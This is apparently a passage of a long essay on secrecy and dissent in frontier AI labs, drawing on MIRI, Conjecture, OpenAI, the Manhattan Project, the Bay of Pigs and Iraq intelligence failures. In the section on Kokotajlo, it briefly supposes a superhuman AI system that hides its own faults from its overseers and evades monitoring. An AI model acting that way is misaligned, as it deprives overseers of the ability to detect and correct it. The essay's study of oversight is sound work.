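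Abram Demski, a researcher who lost his job when MIRI closed his team, took a similar view of secrecy's drawbacks in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). He wrote that secretive research lacks the feedback of public research and seemed significantly slower as a result, "contrary to some views at MIRI". He still thought some work should be secret, but he had never been clear on what would happen if MIRI discovered something good enough to use. A secret safety method can't make anyone else's AI safer until somebody shares it, so a group needs to know who will receive it and when.

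### Conjecture and Safe Superintelligence

Conjecture, a London company, was more systematic. Its founders came from EleutherAI, a group known for releasing AI models openly, but they expected some of their safety research to produce ideas that would speed up dangerous AI. They called such ideas infohazards, meaning information that does harm if it spreads, and in 2022 they published their rules for handling them. The *Internal Infohazard Policy* acknowledges that sharing information makes people better at safety research.

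Each project was classified as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, while members of named groups could know about a private one. One coordinator, the chief executive Connor Leahy, had access to everything. Employees weren't even supposed to know how many secret projects existed unless they needed to.

Conjecture justified these limits with a calculation much like the leak formula. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that they all do is 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. Conjecture didn't specify a time period for these figures. The policy was meant to stop accidents rather than spies, so the right comparison is the Manhattan Project's rate of careless leaks. That rate would give each person about a 98% chance of keeping quiet for three years, so Conjecture's more optimistic figures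 look reasonable.

Some of the rules would suit a larger company. The rules covered only information that could speed up the development of AGI, and explicitly excluded anything that was merely bad for Conjecture's reputation. If asked directly whether they were keeping secrets, employees had to admit it. The company would dismiss anyone, including its leaders, who leaked on purpose, but it treated mistakes leniently so that people would report them.

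The rules also made it much easier to create a secret than to end one. Anyone could ask for a new project to be secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Making a private project public required the agreement of every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. If ten members each had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, all ten would agree only 35% of the time. Employees were supposed to share secret information verbally where possible, which makes theft harder but leaves less for a reviewer to check later.

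Beren (2023), a researcher who had worked at Conjecture, wrote in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* that he was at first persuaded of the need to keep risky ideas secret, but changed his mind after seeing how strict secrecy rules worked in practice. He blamed the problems he saw on ordinary social dynamics rather than bad intentions. He still thought that someone who found a way to train models a hundred times faster should generally keep it quiet.

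Secrecy can also hurt safety research more than the research it is meant to slow down. Far more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe, and capabilities researchers get quicker feedback from experiments. If they keep sharing ideas while safety researchers stop, the gap between the two fields may grow. Today's frontier companies share less than academics do, which weakens this argument somewhat.

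Conjecture is still small. Built In's *Conjecture* lists 17 employees and describes the company as developing a more controllable kind of AI and selling it to businesses. Outside critics have called its research poor and said it engaged too little with other researchers. Secrecy may have contributed to these problems, but so may inexperience, and outsiders can't easily separate their effects.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. has told the public even less. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with two others in June 2024 and said that a safe superintelligence would be its first product. In spring 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion, when it had about twenty employees and no product. The Wall Street Journal reported that job candidates had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, before an interview. MIRI had worried that donors wouldn't fund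 work they couldn't see, but Sutskever's reputation was evidently enough for these investors.

A valuation is a poor measure of research, so it doesn't show whether secrecy has helped or hurt the company. Sutskever has moved somewhat toward openness. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, partly because people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI until they see it.

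Researchers who are happy with secrecy have little reason to write about it, and may not be allowed to, so the people who have publicly changed their minds are a biased sample. Their accounts are useful for identifying particular problems, but not for estimating how often secrecy goes wrong.

### Models that stay inside the company

The frontier companies are much larger than these groups, but they may keep their best models just as private. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They asked whether companies would release models that could do AI research. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought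 it was more complicated.

The paper's abstract reports that 17 of 25 interviewees expected companies to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal or government use. That is higher than the earlier figure, but for a looser prediction, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Neither is a reliable estimate of what AI researchers in general think, because the interviewers invited 182 people, didn't choose them at random, and used an AI model to sort the answers into categories.

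In 12 interviews, researchers said a company might withhold a model because releasing it would help competitors catch up. In ten, they mentioned limited computing power, since a chip serving customers can't also be used for research. One person estimated that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. In six interviews, researchers raised security concerns, including the risk of distillation.

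Researchers who expected public release mostly gave financial reasons. A startup founder said that AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and that investors want to see growing revenue. Others thought the government would intervene, or that the secret would get out anyway through spies, departing staff or rivals making the same discovery.

A company can also protect its best model and still bring in money by selling a weaker model trained on the best one's outputs. Customers would then be testing a different system from the one doing the company's research, so their complaints might not reveal the research system's faults.

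Keeping models private also affects researchers outside the companies that build them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that some feel their work is less relevant without access to the leading models. If they join a company to get that access, fewer independent people are left to check what it does.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project, which published his essay against training AGI in secret. The essay starts from a delay of three to nine months before a model is released. GPT-4 fits that range, since OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work before releasing it. Kokotajlo expects leaders to keep AGI secret for longer, because they will fear public backlash, competitors and being shut down, and to use it in the meantime to build something more powerful.

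A few dozen specialists would check the system, but a similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. Suppose the specialists propose a redesign that might let them monitor what the system is thinking, but that would cause a long delay and make the system perform much worse. The people deciding whether to adopt it would be the ones who had approved the current design. The AI Futures Project expects them to be biased toward believing that they haven't been taking huge risks. This kind of bias lets what Kantrowitz calls cherished errors go uncorrected.

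With most software, a fault the developers miss eventually shows up and someone fixes it. Kokotajlo worries about faults that lead an AI system to hide them. If the system is more capable than its overseers and has broad permissions, one such fault could be catastrophic. He concludes that the most likely result of secret development is a superhuman system that its makers wrongly believe they can trust.

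Kokotajlo fears that AGI would give a tiny group enormous power over everyone else, even if it did exactly what its owners wanted. He used to think the best protection was for well-meaning people to build it first, but he now thinks they would be tempted to misuse that power too. Leaders who feared prosecution for earlier reckless decisions, for instance, might ask the system how to avoid a trial.

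He suggests giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model a company uses internally. The company would also let employees publicly criticize its safety argument without approval.

Ten thousand people is more than 300 times as many as thirty, but the benefit is probably smaller than that ratio suggests, because many of them would find the same faults. Kwa's team needed only one good critic. Kokotajlo accepts that the same small group would still make the decisions, though better-informed people would be arguing with it. The first few independent experts would probably help much more than the last few thousand, as long as the company listened to them.

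### Would disclosure help rivals?

Publishing what a model can do could show competitors which research directions work and help them raise money to follow. Giving ten thousand outside users access would also give competitors more chances to copy the model's abilities from its answers. At the Los Alamos rate, there is about a 98% chance that at least one of ten thousand people would betray a secret within nine months. The users wouldn't have the weights, so the loss would be smaller than if the weights were stolen, but the company should assume that anything users can see will reach its rivals.

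Kokotajlo replies that rivals will find out anyway and are already racing. This is fairly persuasive about China, but less so about small developers who release their models openly or about other American companies, which probably can't spy on one another as well as Soviet intelligence spied on Los Alamos. The size of the speedup matters a great deal, but nobody has measured it.

A company can reduce the problem by choosing whom to admit. Giving access to thirty carefully chosen researchers would carry much less risk than giving it to ten thousand, and would keep much of the benefit.

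### What OpenAI published and what it kept

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 only partly fits Kokotajlo's predictions. The company loudly publicized what an unreleased model could do. Some researchers in the interview study had expected this, since AI companies like to boast about their capabilities. But these results don't amount to AGI, and a company might be much quieter about a system that could replace its own researchers.

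Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that it solved or made progress on 372 of them (about 9%). That is remarkable for research problems, but readers have to trust OpenAI's count of the problems it tried. A company that publishes only its successes can make a model look more reliable than it is, and outsiders can't retry the failed problems because they don't have access to the model.

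About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. That leaves roughly 400 papers for human readers to check. OpenAI withdrew the three papers over a sign error. If an outside reader found the error, publication exposed a mistake the company had missed. The case is weaker evidence for the value of outside readers if OpenAI's own staff found it, since publication may only have led them to look again.

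Three withdrawals out of 722 is a rate of 0.4%, but that counts only the errors found in one day. Mathematicians can take months to check a difficult proof, so the final number may be higher. They don't need OpenAI's permission to do this, because a complete proof contains everything needed to check it. But checking whether the model itself is safe would require access that OpenAI did not give.

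## Protecting disagreement inside a closed group

When outsiders can't test a secret model, only the people working on it can object to it. A company could pick thirty excellent people and still hear no objections if each assumes the others agree.

### Janis's theory of groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis made this problem famous in the early 1970s. After a failed invasion of Cuba, President Kennedy had asked how he and his advisers could have been so stupid. Janis started from that question in *Groupthink*. They were obviously not stupid, so he looked for the fault in how they behaved as a group.

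He thought that members of a close group can want agreement so much that they stop judging their options realistically. Beyond any fear of punishment, they come to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes, and this danger is greater in friendlier groups.

*Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) lists the full theory's conditions for groupthink. The group is close-knit and cut off from outside experts, its leader pushes a preferred answer, and it doesn't search hard for information. It is also under stress, with little hope of finding anything better than the leader's plan. A secret project cuts itself off from outside experts on purpose, and a race with a rival can easily put it under stress.

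Janis described eight symptoms of groupthink. Members think the group can't fail, explain away warnings, take the group's morality for granted, and hold crude views of its opponents. They pressure doubters, keep quiet about their own doubts, and mistake the resulting silence for agreement. Some become "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the leader.

Janis also proposed nine remedies. Leaders should invite criticism from everyone and keep their own preferences to themselves at first. A devil's advocate should argue against the majority at each meeting, and the group should sometimes split in two. It should also study any warning signs from its rivals and hold a "second-chance" meeting to air remaining doubts before a final decision. The other three remedies share the secret with more people: outside teams working on the same question, visiting experts, and trusted colleagues whom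 members consult in their own departments. Janis admitted that outside teams might increase the risk of leaks.

### Whom secrecy kept out of the Bay of Pigs planning

Janis's main case was the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 17, 1961, when about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

*Survey Report by CIA Inspector General Kirkpatrick, October 1961* found that the head of the Cuban branch's regular intelligence section could not enter the project's war room for security reasons and had no clearance for aerial photographs. The officers who interpreted the intelligence were also working day and night to prepare the invasion. They concluded that the landing would set off a popular uprising, and this became an essential part of the case for going ahead. Nobody outside the project reviewed their conclusion,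 although other American intelligence studies put Castro's forces at 32,000 soldiers and 200,000 militia.

Some of the plan's critics inside the government had learned of it only by luck. Chester Bowles, the second-ranking official at the State Department, found out when he sat in for his boss at a meeting, and Senator William Fulbright read about it in the newspapers. Secrecy also created one of Janis's rival teams by accident. According to *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998), the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, began their own study of how to remove Castro in January 1961 because they didn't know that the CIA already had a plan. Their committee correctly concluded that removing him would definitely take American backing.

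The Joint Chiefs' review of the CIA's Bay of Pigs plan did little good. The Chiefs toned down their committee's doubts because they thought the operation was the CIA's business, and they gave it "a fair chance" of success. The general who had led the committee later said they expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy's advisers took it as an endorsement.

The White House meetings didn't bring out the doubts either. Kennedy asked skeptical questions, but he let the CIA's representatives answer each one immediately and never asked who else shared the worry. On April 4 he invited Fulbright to speak against the plan, then polled his advisers right away. None of them voted no, though several later claimed to have had serious doubts. The historian Arthur Schlesinger had written a memo opposing the invasion, but he was new to government and feared getting a "name as a nuisance".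 Kennedy didn't ask for his view until after the meeting.

The planners had moved the landing to a bay surrounded by swamps, eighty miles from the mountains, but this basic fact never came up in discussion. About a week before the invasion, Kennedy still thought the exiles could "melt into the mountains" if things went wrong.

Castro's government, meanwhile, was quite well informed. Four months before the landing, Cuban agents reported on the exiles' training base in Guatemala, estimating the number of bombers and noting that most were painted black, according to the National Security Archive (2026). Even after the *New York Times* published the camp's location in January, the CIA kept its own intelligence officer out of the war room.

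Groupthink isn't the only explanation for the decision. Kirkpatrick mostly blamed poor organization and staffing inside the CIA. *Bay of Pigs Volume V* (Pfeiffer, 2016), a draft history by a CIA historian, strongly disputed those findings, though the agency's chief historians criticized its polemical tone and never finished it. Kennedy also faced political pressure. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, asked him whether he would be less anti-Communist than Eisenhower. Dulles also warned of a "disposal problem" if Kennedy canceled the invasion, because the exiles would wander around the United States telling everyone about it. Kennedy might have gone ahead even if his advisers had argued freely.

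The disposal problem applies to any secret project. Canceling one leaves disappointed people who know about it, which gives its leaders another reason not to cancel.

### What later studies support

Groupthink is far better known than the evidence for it warrants. Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years, and few of the experiments produced the bad decisions that the theory predicts. According to an article in The Psychologist, there is no empirical support for groupthink as a complete syndrome. This matters because Janis, who developed the theory, insisted that a few of the symptoms weren't enough to show that a group had groupthink.

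Laboratory studies gave little support to Janis's view that friendliness is the main cause of groupthink. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed eleven studies in which researchers created close groups through methods such as putting friends together or telling strangers that their personalities matched. This usually had little effect, and in one experiment the less friendly groups censored themselves more.

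The leader's behavior mattered more consistently. In several experiments, groups whose leaders pushed a solution discussed fewer options and used less of the available information. In another experiment, people who knew they would have to justify their decision found it harder to agree and made less risky choices. A secret group doesn't feel that pressure if it expects nobody to examine its decisions.

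Only one laboratory study tested isolation from outsiders, the condition most relevant to secrecy. As Janis predicted, isolated groups considered fewer alternatives and made worse decisions. But they felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often, which he did not predict. The participants were students working on class projects, so we can learn little from the study about people with security clearances.

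Historical comparisons gave results similar to those of the experiments. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared ten government decisions and linked groupthink to faulty structures and procedures, but not to how close-knit the group was. They relied on books by writers who already knew which decisions had ended badly, and this probably made the faults look more obvious.

The researcher Clark McCauley concluded that some of Kennedy's advisers went along with the Bay of Pigs plan without being convinced. This makes the problem easier to fix, because a secret ballot could reveal a lot when people are keeping quiet about their doubts. It would be useless if they had talked themselves out of those doubts.

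Compartments create a different problem, which psychologists have studied more thoroughly. In experiments where each member of a group gets different facts and the group can find the best answer only by combining them, people tend to discuss what everyone already knows. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined the results of 65 such studies and found that groups with scattered facts were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts. Participants were free to tell each other everything, but members of a compartmentalized project are not.

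### The source nobody could question

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. After the invasion in March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. CNM's *Groupthink and Presidential Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, groups the Iraq war with the Bay of Pigs as mistaken White House decisions.

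The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came mainly from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence questioned him from early 2000 and passed on summaries, which became about 100 American reports. The Germans refused to let the Americans interview him and said he disliked Americans.

Only one American official is known to have met Curveball before the war, a doctor who took a blood sample in May 2000. The doctor thought Curveball might have a hangover and was surprised that he spoke good English, because the Germans had said he couldn't. In February 2003 the doctor read a draft of Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations, saw how much it relied on Curveball, and wrote to a CIA colleague to object. The colleague answered that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said. Powell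 used the claim the next day. CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, and the agency withdrew his reports two months later. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had made up the story.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's July 2004 report found that most of the estimate's main judgments were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. The committee blamed "group think", in which analysts treated ambiguous evidence as proof and played down contrary evidence. The agencies had procedures for challenging assumptions, including devil's advocates and red teams, but hadn't used them. The committee also criticized the CIA for keeping information about its sources from analysts who needed it.

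The Robb-Silberman commission, which President Bush had appointed, reported in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraqi weapons. It found that daily briefings had repeated claims from a few sources so often that the repetition looked like independent confirmation. The Defense Intelligence Agency had decided in May 2002 that another source on the mobile laboratories was making things up, but it didn't withdraw his reports, and Powell's speech used them too. Neither investigation found that politicians had pressured analysts into changing their conclusions, though the commission thought the atmosphere had discouraged skepticism.

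Janis's theory fits this case poorly. The political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out that it describes small groups, while many analysts in separate agencies made these judgments. They also had a sensible reason for suspicion, since Iraq had hidden weapons programs before. Restricted access explains the Curveball mistake better, because even a skeptical analyst could not have learned from Curveball's reports that he had been hungover or that he spoke good English.

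Some analysts did object in writing. Energy Department experts said that certain aluminum tubes were probably for rockets, not for uranium centrifuges, as the CIA believed. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program at all. The estimate included both dissents, but they had little effect on the decision to go to war. According to the commission, CIA analysts who pressed for a reassessment after the invasion had to leave their unit.

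### Technical arguments at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project handled technical disagreement much better. In April 1943 the physicist Seth Neddermeyer proposed implosion, which most of his senior colleagues thought impractical. They preferred to fire one piece of bomb fuel into another with a gun. Oppenheimer let Neddermeyer try his idea with a small team. In 1944 the laboratory discovered that plutonium from the reactors would go off too early in a gun, which would ruin the explosion. It then reorganized around implosion, and without Neddermeyer's team it would have had to start almost from nothing.

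Oppenheimer also let Edward Teller think about hydrogen bombs instead of doing the detailed implosion calculations, which Teller did not want to do. Oppenheimer gave the calculations to a British group that included Klaus Fuchs. This was good management, but it helped Fuchs, who was a spy, get close to the laboratory's most important secret.

Junior people at Los Alamos could contradict famous ones. In a talk about his time there, Feynman recalled that Niels Bohr asked to see him before meeting the senior physicists because Feynman was the only one who would tell Bohr that an idea was crazy.

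These arguments were relatively safe because everyone wanted the bomb to work, and an experiment could usually settle who was right. Arguing about whether the United States should use the bomb was riskier, because no experiment could settle the question and anyone who raised it might be proposing to waste everybody's work.

### Rotblat leaves quietly

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, joined the project because he feared a German bomb. Forty years later, he wrote that he had heard Groves say at a dinner in March 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late in 1944, he learned that Germany had given up its bomb program, and he asked to leave.

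Security officers had a file that accused Rotblat of planning to spy for the Soviets. He showed them that parts of it were plainly false, and they let him leave on condition that he didn't tell his colleagues why. He told his colleagues he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland, and that worry was real. He left on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat was a rare exception in leaving the bomb project, according to *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002). Feynman later said with regret that in the race to finish, he forgot to think about why he had joined. Rotblat's departure could have reminded him, but the people who stayed never heard the real reason for it.

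### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

Scientists at the Chicago laboratory had finished most of their work by 1945 and had more time to think. When younger scientists wanted to discuss the bomb's future, the Army ordered them to meet only in twos and threes, but they organized seminars anyway. Because of the secrecy, the doubters didn't know how many others shared their doubts. John Simpson, one of the younger scientists, recalled that he hadn't known senior colleagues were already discussing the same questions.

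On June 11, 1945, seven scientists led by James Franck signed a report to the secretary of war. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make international control of atomic weapons harder. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first. Arthur Compton, who ran their laboratory, forwarded the report and wrote in an accompanying note that it left out two important considerations. Byers says Compton's claim was wrong.

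The report came after the committee advising President Truman had recommended, on June 1, using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible. Compton seems not to have told his staff that the committee would give such advice. Four scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, replied to the report on June 16 that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

Leo Szilard, who had also complained that compartmentalization delayed the bomb, then drafted a petition to Truman. Early drafts opposed using the bomb at all. The final version, dated July 17, said that atomic attacks on Japan could not be justified until the United States had published detailed peace terms and given Japan a chance to surrender. Seventy people signed it, including Szilard. Totals that include the earlier drafts and a version at Oak Ridge differ, ranging from 65 to 150 in the National Museum of Nuclear Science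 & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

Compartments kept the number of signers down because most workers didn't know there was a bomb to object to. If about 1% knew, as Wellerstein guesses, there were roughly 1,250 possible signers at the project's peak. At Oak Ridge, the petition spread quickly until the military stopped it. At Los Alamos, Teller planned to collect signatures, but he said Oppenheimer talked him out of it by arguing that scientists shouldn't meddle in politics. Oppenheimer had advised the government on the question the petition raised a few weeks earlier.

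Szilard sent the petition through official channels, as Groves had demanded. It went from Compton to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves, who held it until August. An assistant to the secretary of war filed it as "Secret", and neither the secretary nor Truman saw it.

It might not have changed Truman's mind. The chemist Lilli Hornig, who worked at Los Alamos, liked the idea but thought the military had already decided. The Chicago scientists were also divided. In a poll of 150 of them that July, only 2% wanted to keep the bomb out of the war, while 46% favored a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. But Truman never learned that some of the people who built the bomb wanted to give Japan a warning.

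The Army had a reasonable security objection to circulating the petition, which implied that the project had a usable bomb. Any honest objection to a secret project's purpose is likely to reveal the secret. That is a good reason to restrict who reads it, but the petition stopped with the man whose project it questioned and never reached Truman, who already knew about the bomb.

Szilard suffered for his opposition. After Hiroshima, Groves looked for evidence that Szilard had broken the Espionage Act, but found none. According to the Department of Energy, Szilard was refused a job at the new Argonne laboratory largely because of Groves's influence. Many of the less famous signers couldn't get clearances for later weapons work, although some no longer wanted to do it.

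### OpenAI's exit agreements

Rotblat's promise to hide his reasons has a modern equivalent. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he said the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth.

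Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to equity and that the company had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature on them. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included similar terms and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns.

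A confidentiality agreement stops a former employee from revealing how to train a model. A non-disparagement agreement stops them from saying that the company is reckless, even though saying so gives away nothing a rival could use. OpenAI could drop non-disparagement agreements without making its secrets any less safe.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They accepted that companies should protect trade secrets. Their most controversial request was that companies not punish people who reveal confidential information about risks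 after other ways of raising concerns have failed.

### Staff who objected in public

What happened to employees who objected publicly in 2025 and 2026 depended on the company and on how they did it.

In February 2025 Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at xAI, posted a personal ranking of AI models that put the company's unreleased Grok 3 behind some competitors. He said xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, and he resigned. In April 2025 Microsoft fired Ibtihal Aboussad, an engineer who had interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary event to protest the company's work for the Israeli military.

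Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, fared better. In October 2025 he publicly criticized the company for sending subpoenas to nonprofits that had opposed it, and said he might be risking his career. He kept his job, and when OpenAI broke up the team he led a few months later, it made him its "chief futurist".

Others left before they spoke publicly. Twelve former OpenAI employees filed a court brief in April 2025 opposing its plan to become a more ordinary company. The researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned in February 2026 and wrote in the *New York Times* criticizing OpenAI's move into advertising. A month later Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon, which she thought was rushed.

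These cases can't show how often companies punish dissent, because someone who objects quietly and then loses a promotion doesn't make the news. Former OpenAI employees can now criticize the company openly, which is encouraging, but most of these disputes were about things the public already knew. Someone who objects to a secret project can't explain why without revealing the project.

Employers also have a good case for confidentiality. People won't discuss half-formed worries honestly if they expect to read them in a newspaper. An employee may leak an alarming test result without knowing that another team has fixed the problem, and the company may be unable to correct the story without revealing more. Even careful people disagree about what is safe to share. In April 2024 OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for an alleged leak. He said he had shown outside researchers a planning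 document after removing anything sensitive. He had also complained to board members about the company's weak security, and he believed this was part of the reason he was fired. OpenAI denied that, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

All this justifies asking people to raise a concern inside the company first, but they should still be able to tell someone other than the person they are complaining about.

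### Comparing the remedies

Appointing a devil's advocate is the easiest of Janis's remedies to adopt. Experiments have often found that groups with one make better decisions than groups that only seek agreement. But in studies published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who really disagreed prompted more original thinking than someone playing the part. People can easily discount an argument when they know the speaker was told to make it. Janis reports that President Johnson used to greet his aide Bill Moyers with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." Johnson's circle tolerated Moyers's doubts about the Vietnam War as long as he kept them within limits, but continued the war.

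A rival team can do more because it reaches its own conclusion before hearing the first team's. The Joint Chiefs' committee shows what this can achieve and how easily a manager can weaken the result. A rival team can also be wrong. In 1976 the CIA gave a group of outside hawks, known as Team B, its secret data on Soviet forces. Team B concluded that the agency had underestimated the threat, but many of its own estimates turned out to be much too high. The choice of members had largely determined the answer. A company should therefore include on its rival team at least one person who expects the project to be safe and one who doesn't, and should give the team's report to the board unedited.

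The best large study of protected channels is by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, who examined about two million reports to internal hotlines at American companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. This doesn't prove that the hotlines were responsible, since well-run companies may encourage people to use them. Most of the reports were about ordinary misconduct rather than whether a project should exist.

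A channel for disagreement can deliver a warning, but it can't ensure that anyone acts on it in time. The State Department has had such a channel for policy disagreements since 1971. In July 2021, about two dozen diplomats in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. Szilard's petition never reached the president, but the secretary of state did read the diplomats' message. Kabul fell a month later, before most of the Afghans who had worked for the Americans could get out.

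Compartments make all these remedies harder to use. If each person who understands a hazard has a 10% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 65% when ten people understand it and 19% when only two do. The percentages are invented, but someone is more likely to speak up when more people understand the hazard, which is a reason to tell more people in the group what the project is for.

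Anonymity is also weak in a group of thirty. If a complaint mentions a fact that only four people know, the project's leader can guess who wrote it. A company can partly solve this by asking everyone in the group the same questions every month, so that nobody stands out by answering. The questions could include whether they think the project should continue and what would make them stop it. They should go out before the leader gives an opinion and well before the decision, because objections can arrive too late to matter, as the Franck Report did by ten days.

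The answers, and any other complaint, should go directly to two or three board members who already know about the project and whose pay doesn't depend on it. They should have to reply in writing within a few days, and they need the power to question anyone on the project and see the original evidence. Otherwise they will be relying on summaries, as the analysts did with Curveball. At the Los Alamos rate of spying, sharing a thirty-person secret with three more people raises the chance of a leak over three years from 4.4% to 4.8%.

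Employees also need someone to go to if the board ignores them. A regulator with cleared staff could hear the whole objection without making it public, and California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report serious risks to the authorities. Without such an option, an employee who believes a secret project is dangerous can only give up or leak information about it.

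## Holding a secret program to account and letting outsiders check it

A warning from an insider does little good unless someone outside the group has the information and the power to act on it. Almost no one outside the Manhattan Project had both. The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the project's secrets, then used secrecy to hide experiments on hospital patients.

### How Congress paid for the bomb

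At first, the money for the Manhattan Project came from Army budget lines with dull names such as "Expediting Production". When that was no longer enough, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and Vannevar Bush briefed House Speaker Sam Rayburn and the House majority and minority leaders in February 1944. Four senators learned of the project in June. These seven legislators got the money approved without a debate.

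Harry Truman ran the Senate committee that investigated waste in war contracts, but he was not told the purpose of the enormous plant being built at Hanford. When his investigators became curious about it in June 1943, Secretary of War Stimson told Truman by telephone that he himself was one of two or three men in the world who knew what it was for. Truman answered that Stimson needn't say another word. When Truman asked again the next year, Stimson still refused to tell him and called him "a nuisance" in his diary.

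In December 1942 Bush told President Roosevelt that the project would cost about $400 million. By August 1945 it had cost more than four times that. The overrun may not have been waste, since nobody had built such factories before, but Congress had no way to find out. In May 1945 the Army took five members of the House Appropriations Committee around Oak Ridge, where they could confirm that the buildings were real but not that the product would work.

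In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the war effort at home, warned Roosevelt about the project's cost and proposed a better check, a review by a few scientists from outside the project. Stimson called an idea of this kind "rather silly" in his diary that month. He showed Roosevelt a list of the project's scientists, including four Nobel Prize winners, and said that practically every physicist of standing was already working on it.

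Stimson was probably about right, which made an outside review hard to arrange. A frontier AI company that hires most of the experts in a subject creates the same difficulty. But Byrnes's reviewers would not have needed to be better physicists than Fermi, as long as they had no stake in the answer.

### The plutonium injections

Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then for the Atomic Energy Commission injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium and told almost none of them what they were getting. The first patient was Ebb Cade, a construction worker at Oak Ridge who had been in a car crash. Another, Albert Stevens, was a house painter in California whose doctors thought he was dying of stomach cancer. He turned out to have an ulcer and lived another twenty years.

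Thousands of people were starting to work with plutonium, and the experiments were meant to help the project use the amount in a worker's urine to estimate how much they had absorbed. During the war even the word "plutonium" was secret, so the doctors had a security reason for saying nothing. That reason ended in 1945, when the Smyth Report described plutonium publicly.

The commission then found another reason for secrecy. In early 1947 one of its officials read a report on the injections and warned of a "devastating lawsuit" if it came out. On April 17 Colonel O. G. Haywood wrote a memo ordering staff to withhold any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits" and to classify it as secret. Haywood didn't mention the Soviet Union or any other enemy.

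Two weeks later the commission's general manager set out conditions, including patient consent, for experiments on patients. The commission therefore knew by then what the rules ought to be, but it made little effort to spread them and did not tell the people who had already received injections. In 1973 researchers brought survivors back for tests without telling them the real reason.

A reporter did more than any official to make the full story public. In 1987 Eileen Welsome of the *Albuquerque Tribune* noticed a mention of the experiments in a government report about buried animal carcasses. She spent six years, on and off, identifying the patients, and published their names in November 1993. Two months later, President Clinton appointed an advisory committee and ordered agencies to search their files on its behalf.

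In October 1995, the committee reported that the government had sponsored about 4,000 radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive tracer and probably hurt nobody. Investigators found no clear sign that plutonium killed any of the 18. But the committee concluded that officials had kept some experiments secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, and recommended compensation in those cases. The families had waited almost fifty years, compared with thirteen for the families in Sverdlovsk.

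Haywood's memo is unusually clear evidence because he wrote down his reason. A careful official today would write "commercially sensitive", and an outsider couldn't check that without reading the withheld document.

In 1997 Clinton ordered that every board approving secret research on people include someone from outside the government. A member who objected could appeal to the head of the agency, and then to the White House. Under that rule, at least one person with no career in the agency would have read about the injections before they happened.

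### Reviewers with clearances

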